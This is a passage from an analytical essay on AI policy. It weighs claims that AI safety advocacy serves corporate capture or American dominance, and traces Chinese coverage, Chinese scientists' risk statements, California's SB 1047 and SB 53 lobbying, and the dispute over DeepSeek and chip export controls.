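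Moskovitz's promise removes most of the personal motive, though a foundation that receives the profits still grows richer if Anthropic does well. Someone who sincerely feared AI might also invest in a safety-minded lab, pay for research and place staff in Congress, so the payments are compatible with either motive. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight made a narrower complaint to Politico, that fellows should not help write laws on subjects where their funder has an interest. The payments support that complaint whatever the funder's motive.

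Almost immediately, Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's story in stronger terms, writing in Fortune's AI newsletter that Horizon was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". But Politico had taken many of the placements it reported from Horizon's own website. It is unclear whether Chinese media covered the story in 2023, or in what form.

### The OpenAI crisis as palace intrigue

Chinese coverage of effective altruism (有效利他主义) is easier to find a month later. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within a week. The board said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it, and its explanation did not mention safety. Chris Lehane, who was advising Altman, insisted that the firing was a coup by rogue effective altruists, an explanation that served Altman's interests.

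Just after Altman's return, the financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) published an explainer that is still available in English on Futu News. The English version is clearly a machine translation, since it calls Altman "Ultraman" throughout (his Chinese name, 奥特曼, is also that of the Japanese television hero). The article describes a "palace fight" in which the clash between effective altruists and their opponents seems to be the "invisible hand". It explains Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, and mentions that someone, reportedly an Anthropic employee, once had thousands of paper clips shaped like OpenAI's logo sent to OpenAI's office.

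Under a subheading about whether three of the four directors who removed Altman were effective altruists, the text suggests that they were. It cites actual connections for two of them. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of an effective-altruist charity, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which an effective-altruist funder supported. Its only evidence for Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, is that his worries resembled theirs and that he had studied under Geoffrey Hinton. Fear of advanced AI is common among people with no connection to effective altruism, so it is weak evidence of membership. Fortune (2023) was more careful and reported that "at least two" directors, McCauley and Toner, had ties to the movement.

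The explainer also claims that open source and decentralisation serve the movement's aims, while a for-profit company contradicts them. This description is closer to OpenAI's founding ideals than to the policies effective altruists were then promoting in Washington. Alstott's licensing plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Chinese readers who relied on the explainer would not have learned that open-model developers saw the movement as a threat.

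The article does include part of the funding story, reporting that Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had pledged billions to the movement's research. But it does not mention the congressional fellows, the licensing proposals or the foundation's links to Anthropic. Without those details, the money looks like large-scale philanthropy and gives little ground for a charge of capture. The article also leaves out Tallinn's second thoughts, reported in Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), where he said that the crisis exposed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism and that the world should not rely on them.

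The ethicists fared worse in the article, where most of the critics are investors or executives: the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Altman. Khosla complained that the directors' beliefs might hold back the benefits of AI. The exception is Shazeda Ahmed, a Princeton researcher who studied the movement and criticized its culture, saying that its fear of extinction left it closed to outside criticism. The article doesn't mention biased systems, exploited workers or binding rules for companies, so its readers mostly saw the safety camp criticized by people who want fewer obstacles to AI. No Chinese researcher or official appears in it.

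The article doesn't read the episode as regulatory capture either. It sets believers in the market against people who would put safety ahead of speed, and so presents the fear of AI as a threat to OpenAI's business. This is hard to square with the view that such fear is a sales technique. If the directors acted out of concern for safety, they were willing to endanger the company. In Yandle's terms, the Baptists tried to remove the bootlegger and lost their own board seats. Andreessen's claim that the bootleggers usually win fits the episode better than his suggestion that professional Baptists are mostly bootleggers.

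Andreessen's view of the crisis was available in Chinese by 23 November. Lichtenberg (2023), in *风险大佬论OpenAI人事地震*, an American article in Fortune's Chinese edition, reported Andreessen's anger at the "doomers" and his claim to have foreseen the crisis. Two articles, one of them a translation, are far too few to represent Chinese coverage of such a large story, and neither shows a Chinese commentator using the crisis to criticize Washington.

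The American reporting did contain material that critics of American power could use against AI safety groups. Politico reported that Horizon fellows worked at the Defense and State Departments, and that the foundation's grantees included two Washington security think tanks as well as RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later added that effective altruists, like national-security hawks, tend to favour restrictions on chip exports to China. But such critics could as easily target accelerationists, who believe technology should advance as fast as possible. In June 2026 the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀) published an essay whose title asks whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0" for the digital age. The original Washington Consensus was a set of free-market policies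 that Washington-based institutions urged on developing countries.

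## 2023–2026: Chinese scientists and readers who take the warnings seriously

In 2023, while American reporters traced the money behind AI safety groups, some of China's best-known AI researchers signed those groups' statements. Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu and founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction published in May 2023, as did Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua as the third. The list of signatories also includes researchers from the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance, and Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI.

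Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed the statement. Goudarzi reported that Emily Bender dismissed it the day it came out as a distraction by "AI bros". That may be a fair account of the executives, but it doesn't explain why Zeng, a professor at a Chinese state academy, signed. However, the statement proposes no rules, so Zeng's signature is not an endorsement of Altman's licensing plan.

### The pause letter in China

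Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The letter says that decisions about the most powerful systems must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", and asks governments to impose a moratorium if the labs won't stop.

Some Chinese professionals signed the letter. Within days, Zeng and three colleagues asked 566 people across China about it in an anonymous online questionnaire, and published the results in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). About 27% supported the pause, and another 6% wanted to pause research on all large models. About 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed a pause.

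Some opponents thought that the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, or that development and governance could go on together. Others said that nobody could make the labs stop. A few thought the models overrated and the fears meaningless. One objection, that the call for a pause was "just a show", comes close to the capture critique, but the survey doesn't record who was supposedly putting on the show or what they hoped to gain. None of the published objections mentions American dominance.

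About 91% of respondents supported a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services, as did 83% of those who opposed the pause. Some respondents who asked for more supervision also warned against "malicious competition" that could lead to monopoly, a fear Andreessen had treated as a reason to reject AI rules.

The numbers warrant some caution because the respondents were not a random sample, and 92% already knew about large models. A "framework" is also vague enough for people with very different fears to support. Zeng argues for stronger AI governance, though he and his colleagues published the opposition to the pause in detail.

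### Who signed what

The most demanding statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao (姚期智), the only Turing Award winner in China, convened the first in October 2023 with Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Xue Lan (薛澜), a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's State Council, joined at the second meeting. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists the signatories of the first three meetings.

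| Statement | Yao | Zhang | Zeng | Xue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Unconfirmed | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Dialogues, Oxford, October 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Dialogues, Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Dialogues, Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
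| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" leaves the question open and does not mean that the person declined to sign.

At Oxford, the scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, according to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The capture critique fits this proposal badly because the proposal covered only leading developers and set the same minimum share for each, whereas a fixed testing fee would take a larger share of a smaller company's budget.

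In Beijing the signatories went further and proposed red lines. They wanted to ban the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Venice statement called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for ways to verify what developers and governments claim about their systems.

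Some signatories did have commercial interests. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs. That doesn't rule out money from foundations, which was the subject of the American reporting in 2023.

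The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, lists Yao and Zhang among the signatories. A Future of Life Institute newsletter also lists Peng Zhang, who appears to be the chief executive of Zhipu, a Chinese developer to which the ban would apply.

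### Their reasons

Yao has been the bluntest. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought either the machines themselves or malicious people using them could cause this. He said this at a major conference in China, so it is hard to dismiss as something he tells only foreigners.

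Zeng explained his reasoning in a February 2026 interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He thinks developers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending and testing their models. Superintelligence is different, he argues, because its abilities could turn even a small mismatch with human values into a catastrophe. Developers usually teach a model human values by training it on people's ratings of its answers, and Zeng expects this to fail with a system that surpasses people in every respect. He would prefer AI that develops empathy and altruism of its own, although he calls this an ideal and doesn't explain how to build it. In the meantime, he says, it is "better to slow down a bit".

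Xue speaks more about cooperation than extinction. On 30 April 2026, he and Zeng joined two Western researchers at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a report from the institute Xue leads, says that all four considered loss of control plausible if nobody acts. Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work on safety technology, shared standards and risk monitoring. He had also co-written an article in *Science* with Yao and others that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

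Zhang and Yao took part in a fifth meeting of the Dialogues, in London in April 2026. Its statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), concerns much more immediate dangers. The participants expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and warned that biological misuse would follow soon after.

None of the four directly answers the charge that such warnings serve the companies. The London statement comes closest. It calls for legally binding thresholds for testing and delayed release, on the grounds that voluntary promises are not enough. For biological risks, it calls for government evaluators to have early access to models, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". These measures would reduce the companies' discretion but not rule out capture, since companies can influence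 the officials who set the thresholds.

The dates are better evidence that Chinese scientists did not get their concern from OpenAI's lobbying in 2023, though they may well have learned from earlier Western researchers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces worries about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to at least the late 2010s. In 2021, an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms requiring AI to remain under human control at all times, two years before Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing.

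### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

In February 2025 several of these people gained a more official platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It debuted at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit as China's counterpart to the institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to reduce AI risks. Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice minister of foreign affairs who had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, promoted it publicly and said it had government support.

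The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It uses a Tsinghua address and phone number. When Singer and colleagues described it in June 2025, it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Unlike Britain's institute, which tests frontier models, the association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, although some of its members do work similar to the British institute's.

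Its launch document does call for early warning of systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and for the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This closely resembles the aim of the RAND licensing proposal that circulated in Washington in 2023, which was to constrain the spread of advanced systems. But the Chinese document makes the United Nations the central forum, whereas Altman had wanted the United States to lead.

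The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name reverses the order. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI 安全 may want to prevent politically sensitive chatbot answers, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Official statements are therefore hard to interpret. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an AI safety supervision system, and mentioned it alongside major public safety issues such as pandemics. The official explanation covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This language is closer to what the scientists had asked for.

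Singer and colleagues think that the government backed the association mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that the scientists' concern is real but still a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Their account fits Yandle's model rather well. The scientists are the Baptists, and the state gains a voice in setting international rules, a form of discourse power. A Chinese writer who accuses Washington of using AI safety for influence would have to consider whether Beijing does the same.

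### What Chinese readers see

The statements show what a few dozen prominent people think. The best evidence about a wider audience comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) by Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Duff examined mainland Chinese coverage of four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. The readership figures below are his estimates.

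| Essay | Main argument or subject | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States can deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | A scenario of a race between the United States and China | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
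| Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Of the 61 main sources, 85% took no position on the essays' claims, and about nine took a side. The specialist account 新智元 (AI Era) summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant", a generous description given that he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Major financial outlets covered all four essays, but there was little state-affiliated coverage. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two, and a state-backed think tank discussed one.

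Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. One translation replaced the party's initials with "large state entities". Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news service, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the party.

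Duff attributes these cuts mostly to individual writers and editors, because the original essays remain accessible in China and some articles discussed the hostile passages openly. Editors may have been censoring themselves, or may have thought readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. The cuts partly explain the friendly tone, because a reader who never saw Amodei's remarks about the party had less reason to suspect that his warnings served American power. That reader might judge him differently after learning his position on chips.

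Duff reads the coverage as "serious, sympathetic engagement", but the 85% figure is for neutral coverage, and a neutral summary may come from a writer who agrees, disagrees or is short of time. The figure better supports a more modest conclusion, that Chinese outlets usually reported these arguments without treating them as a corporate or American trick. Duff also suggests that such coverage may influence Chinese officials and AI developers, which is plausible, but he did not test it.

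The choice of essays also matters, because all four are about the future of advanced AI and none is about a lobbying dispute, where an accusation of capture would come up more naturally. The study appeared on 18 May 2026, before that summer's quarrels over Anthropic and open-weight models. It is not fully independent of the research on the Chinese association, because Oliver Guest, who co-authored that research, suggested and supervised Duff's project.

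### Accepting the risk, disputing the remedy

Fu Ying believes the warnings but rejects a Western remedy. In an opinion article on the association's launch, she urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risk despite their rivalry. According to Singer and colleagues, she also used the article to disagree with Bengio, who had warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency also makes problems easier to find. China has many of the leading open-source developers, so her position suits Chinese industry. As with LeCun and Altman, this is a reason to check her argument rather than dismiss it.

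Yao and Zhang ended up closer to Bengio. The London statement calls testing and delay especially important for frontier open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model after its release. It asks each leading AI country to build its own capacity for evaluation, which would let Chinese officials test Chinese models by Chinese methods, and it does not ask for the limits on chip exports to China that Amodei wanted. These points separate it from Anthropic's programme, although a critic could say that the two Chinese scientists had endorsed that programme, because Amodei also called for compulsory tests in July 2026.

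Westerners combine these views too. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2023 essay that accused the national-security camp of protecting leading companies, also signed the extinction statement. A Chinese commentator could sign it and still conclude that Anthropic's proposals mostly help Anthropic. The signatures contradict the claim that only American companies and their allies fear catastrophe, but Washington may still have found that fear useful.

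## 2024–2026: What the AI companies lobbied for, and what independent advocates wanted

The scientists' signatures show that people with nothing to sell also fear catastrophe, but they don't show how the companies used that fear in their lobbying. If the leading AI firms want rules that burden their rivals, we would expect them to support such rules when a legislature is about to pass them, as California's was in 2024.

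### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill applied only to very large models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the law and risen only with inflation.

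A developer above the line had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it. It also had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer judged that risk itself and did not need permission to release the model. This was much lighter than the licence Altman had suggested to the Senate a year earlier.

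A start-up that trained its own model for $5 million had no obligations under the bill, so the usual complaint that fixed compliance costs hurt small companies is weak. The complaint about open-weight models is stronger. The bill required developers' safety protocols to include tests of what might happen if someone fine-tuned the model or removed its safeguards. A company can prevent most of that if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not if it publishes them. The bill would therefore probably have burdened Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the capture critique implies that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it.

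### Who lobbied for what

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, listed it among the many in Silicon Valley that had put up "staunch resistance". Google, whose best models are closed, told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation. OpenAI and Google, the two companies best placed to gain from a burden on open models, were therefore on the same side as Meta, which published such models.

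Small firms and their investors also opposed the bill. More than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator signed a letter saying that its vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quoted its claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Andrew Ng argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that the bill stifled open source in the name of safety. The non-profit Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, according to Roll Call. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a legislative tally in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new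 tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it to hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than police their safety practices before any harm had occurred. Legislators made some of the changes. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, also said that California should probably pass the bill.

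This record does little to support the claim that frontier labs as a group wanted safety rules to shut out competitors. OpenAI and Google opposed a bill that would have hurt open models more than their own. Anthropic fits the claim better, but it gave the bill only lukewarm support, and only after pushing to weaken it. Lovely (2024) drew the opposite conclusion in *The Nation*, arguing that AI's leading industrialists say they want regulation until someone tries to regulate them.

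Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which was close to Ng's old argument for regulating applications. Ng opened his next letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!", even though a law based on Newsom's first objection could have reached start-ups that SB 1047 did not cover.

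### Fei-Fei Li in Chinese

The best-known opponent among Chinese readers was probably Fei-Fei Li (李飞飞), a Beijing-born computer scientist at Stanford. Fortune's Chinese edition published her article against the bill, *加州AI法案将损害美国生态系统* (Li 2024), on 10 August 2024, with the English original underneath. Li argued that the bill would most harm those already at a disadvantage to the technology giants, namely universities, the public sector and "little tech". She added that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes, a complaint that recalls Gebru and Bender's.

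Several of her objections do not match the bill that the legislature passed at the end of that month.

| Li's objection | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| A "kill switch" might delete programs that others had downloaded and built on | Shutdown applied only to copies that the developer controlled |
| The threshold was a certain amount of compute or a cost of $100 million | Both conditions had to hold |
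| The original developer would be liable for any misuse | Excluded harms that the developer's model did not cause or materially enable |
| It would cripple academic AI, which needed more public investment | Planned a public computing cluster, if the legislature paid for it |

Li may have been reading an earlier draft. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes a spring version with a looser definition that did not depend on compute alone. But Marcus, who had supported licensing at the 2023 hearing, told her in an open letter that her account did not match his understanding of the bill. Yoshua Bengio called the bill "light touch" in a reply to Li that Fortune ran in English on 15 August (Bengio 2024, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*). Her worry about open models still had some basis, because the duty to test for other people's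 modifications remained in the final text.

The translation is mostly faithful. It accurately renders "little tech" as 小型科技公司 ("small technology companies"), but this loses the link to Andreessen Horowitz, which had used the phrase as the name of its political programme a month earlier. The page introduces Li as the "godmother of AI" (人工智能教母) and doesn't mention her start-up, World Labs, which named Andreessen Horowitz as a lead investor that September. Li's interests are as relevant to her arguments as Anthropic's are to its own.

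Li never says that large companies wanted the bill. She calls it well-meaning and worries about its effects on America's AI industry, not about American power. Her article is therefore neither a capture reading nor a hegemony reading, and a Chinese writer who cited it as evidence of a corporate plot would be adding a claim she doesn't make. One translated American op-ed is a very small sample of what Chinese media published about SB 1047.

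### From licences to transparency

In May 2025, two years after he proposed licensing, Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places OpenAI's 2023 campaign for licensing in a period when safety was "top of mind" for many policymakers and developers. It reports that the federal government has since opposed state rules on frontier AI.

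Altman's reversal on licensing is hard to explain by either a wish to keep rivals out or a fear of catastrophe, because by 2025 OpenAI had more rivals and the models were more capable. Perhaps he asked for licensing when it was popular and unlikely to pass, and dropped it when it was neither popular nor useful. That would make him opportunistic, but it would not make the licence a barrier to competitors.

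California tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting critical incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, credits the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. Li helped lead that group, so her 2024 article alone gives a rather incomplete picture of her views on AI law.

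Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company had published a safety policy since 2023, so the law required little that it wasn't already doing, while competitors with less extensive policies had to catch up. A former congressional staffer had told researchers in early 2024 that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that rivals must operate "at that level". This is the most plausible form of the capture critique in the state record, but the rivals affected were other large companies, because the revenue threshold spared the small developers whom Ng and Li wanted to protect.

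New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both OpenAI and Anthropic spoke favourably of the result. By then a political committee called Leading the Future had announced a campaign against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The committee had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but his donation makes the company's comments on the act hard to take at face value. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

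A good deal of the AI industry's political spending has gone toward opposing safety rules, though Anthropic has spent money supporting them. Critics who describe "the AI industry" as a lobby either for or against safety rules therefore leave out part of this spending.

### What research on industry influence found

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked congressional staff, academics, and experts from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation what capture of American AI policy would look like. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

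They speak of capture only where industry's influence produces a policy that harms the public interest. Lobbying alone does not qualify, nor does a bad law that industry had no part in. Like Steven Vogel, they include influence that weakens or prevents a rule as well as influence that obtains one.

Most of the interviewees worried about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought that regulatory moats were not yet a goal, because developers still had to commercialise their products successfully. Another said that building regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, since the price already keeps most newcomers out. But a start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still adapt an open one, and that was the competition that worried Google's Luke Sernau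 in 2023.

Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems and solutions officials discuss, as a channel of influence. It came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and industry's influence on academic research in 10. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. They also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Yet most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

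One of the study's examples of agenda-setting matters for the hegemony reading. Citing a single interview and a press report, Wei and colleagues write that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. Andreessen Horowitz made much the same argument against SB 1047 on its website. In both cases, they invoked American dominance to try to stop safety rules. Anthropic has invoked it too, but to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

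The researchers interviewed seventeen experts, chosen partly for convenience, so the study cannot show how common a view is. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047. The study's first author was a fellow at RAND, which had received AI money from Open Philanthropy, so a sceptic could call it the safety camp's account of its opponents. But other research with a different outlook points the same way. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, catalogued 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found that the most common justifications were all arguments for fewer rules, namely that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint.

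*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against central AI regulation and warns that a government regulator would be open to capture, but it concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades. It says that other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, might instead press a regulator to protect them.

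### The advocates

Three advocacy groups, and no AI company, sponsored SB 1047. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. After the veto, the groups issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), calling the decision a setback for responsible AI development and promising more work on legislation.

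Advocates have also wanted more than the companies would accept. In November 2025, as Congress debated a national standard, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, was a good first step but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country. The group argued that nobody checks whether a company keeps its published commitments, and that no standard sets how good those commitments must be. A company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a system already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

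In a column about Anthropic, She Zongming jokes that the man shouting about thieves also sells the safes. The comparison is fair comment on a company with something to gain, but it is misleading when applied to everyone who asks for safety rules. In Sacramento in 2024, the loudest advocates of regulation had nothing to sell, while most of the AI companies that might have profited from it urged the governor to reject it. Anthropic's stock-market plans also cannot explain why ARI thinks a law Anthropic likes is too weak.

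OpenAI has had a similar suspicion. In 2025 it subpoenaed the youth group, now called Encode, which had backed Musk's attempt in court to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the group's campaign. Encode denied that Musk funded it, and its lawyer accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate a critic while the legislature was considering SB 53.

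However, the labs and the advocates are not cleanly separated. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was also an adviser to Musk's xAI, and that Open Philanthropy funded his centre. One of SB 1047's sponsors thus had a direct tie to one of the few developers whose owner supported the bill. Staff also move, like the Senate fellow who came to Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. Ideas move too, since the published safety frameworks that SB 53 makes compulsory began as voluntary company policies. Several interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study worried that such policies set the agenda for regulation.

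The two groups are hardest to separate where money connects them. Brad Carson, a former congressman, heads ARI and also helps lead Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic. ARI published its criticism of SB 53 about three months before that donation, so the donation can't have bought it. A later ARI statement that agreed with Anthropic would deserve more scrutiny, especially of whether the rule ARI recommended would cost Anthropic anything.

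## 2025: Chip controls, calls to ban Chinese models and the Chinese replies

The fights over SB 1047 and SB 53 were mostly about what American companies owed the American public, and Chinese commentators could follow them as outsiders. That became harder after DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released an open-weight model called R1 on 20 January 2025. The German broadcaster DW (2025) told its Chinese readers that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American store, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek in any form.

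The American government had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese companies already had a grievance against it. In 2025 they also had one against the frontier labs, which publicly asked for tighter restrictions and named China in their requests. David Sacks, the White House adviser whom She Zongming later quoted against Anthropic, sided with the labs that January, saying there was strong evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

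### Amodei's case for a unipolar world

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei disputed the widespread view that R1 proved the chip controls had failed. By his guess, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, but companies spend the savings on smarter models. He therefore expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He argued that smugglers can hide purchases on that scale but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion, so well-enforced controls could still stop China from getting the millions of chips it would need.

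He also wanted a ban on the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China. If the controls held, he expected a "unipolar world" in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models, though he was unsure how long it would last. If they failed, he feared that China would direct more of its talent and money to military uses and take the lead.

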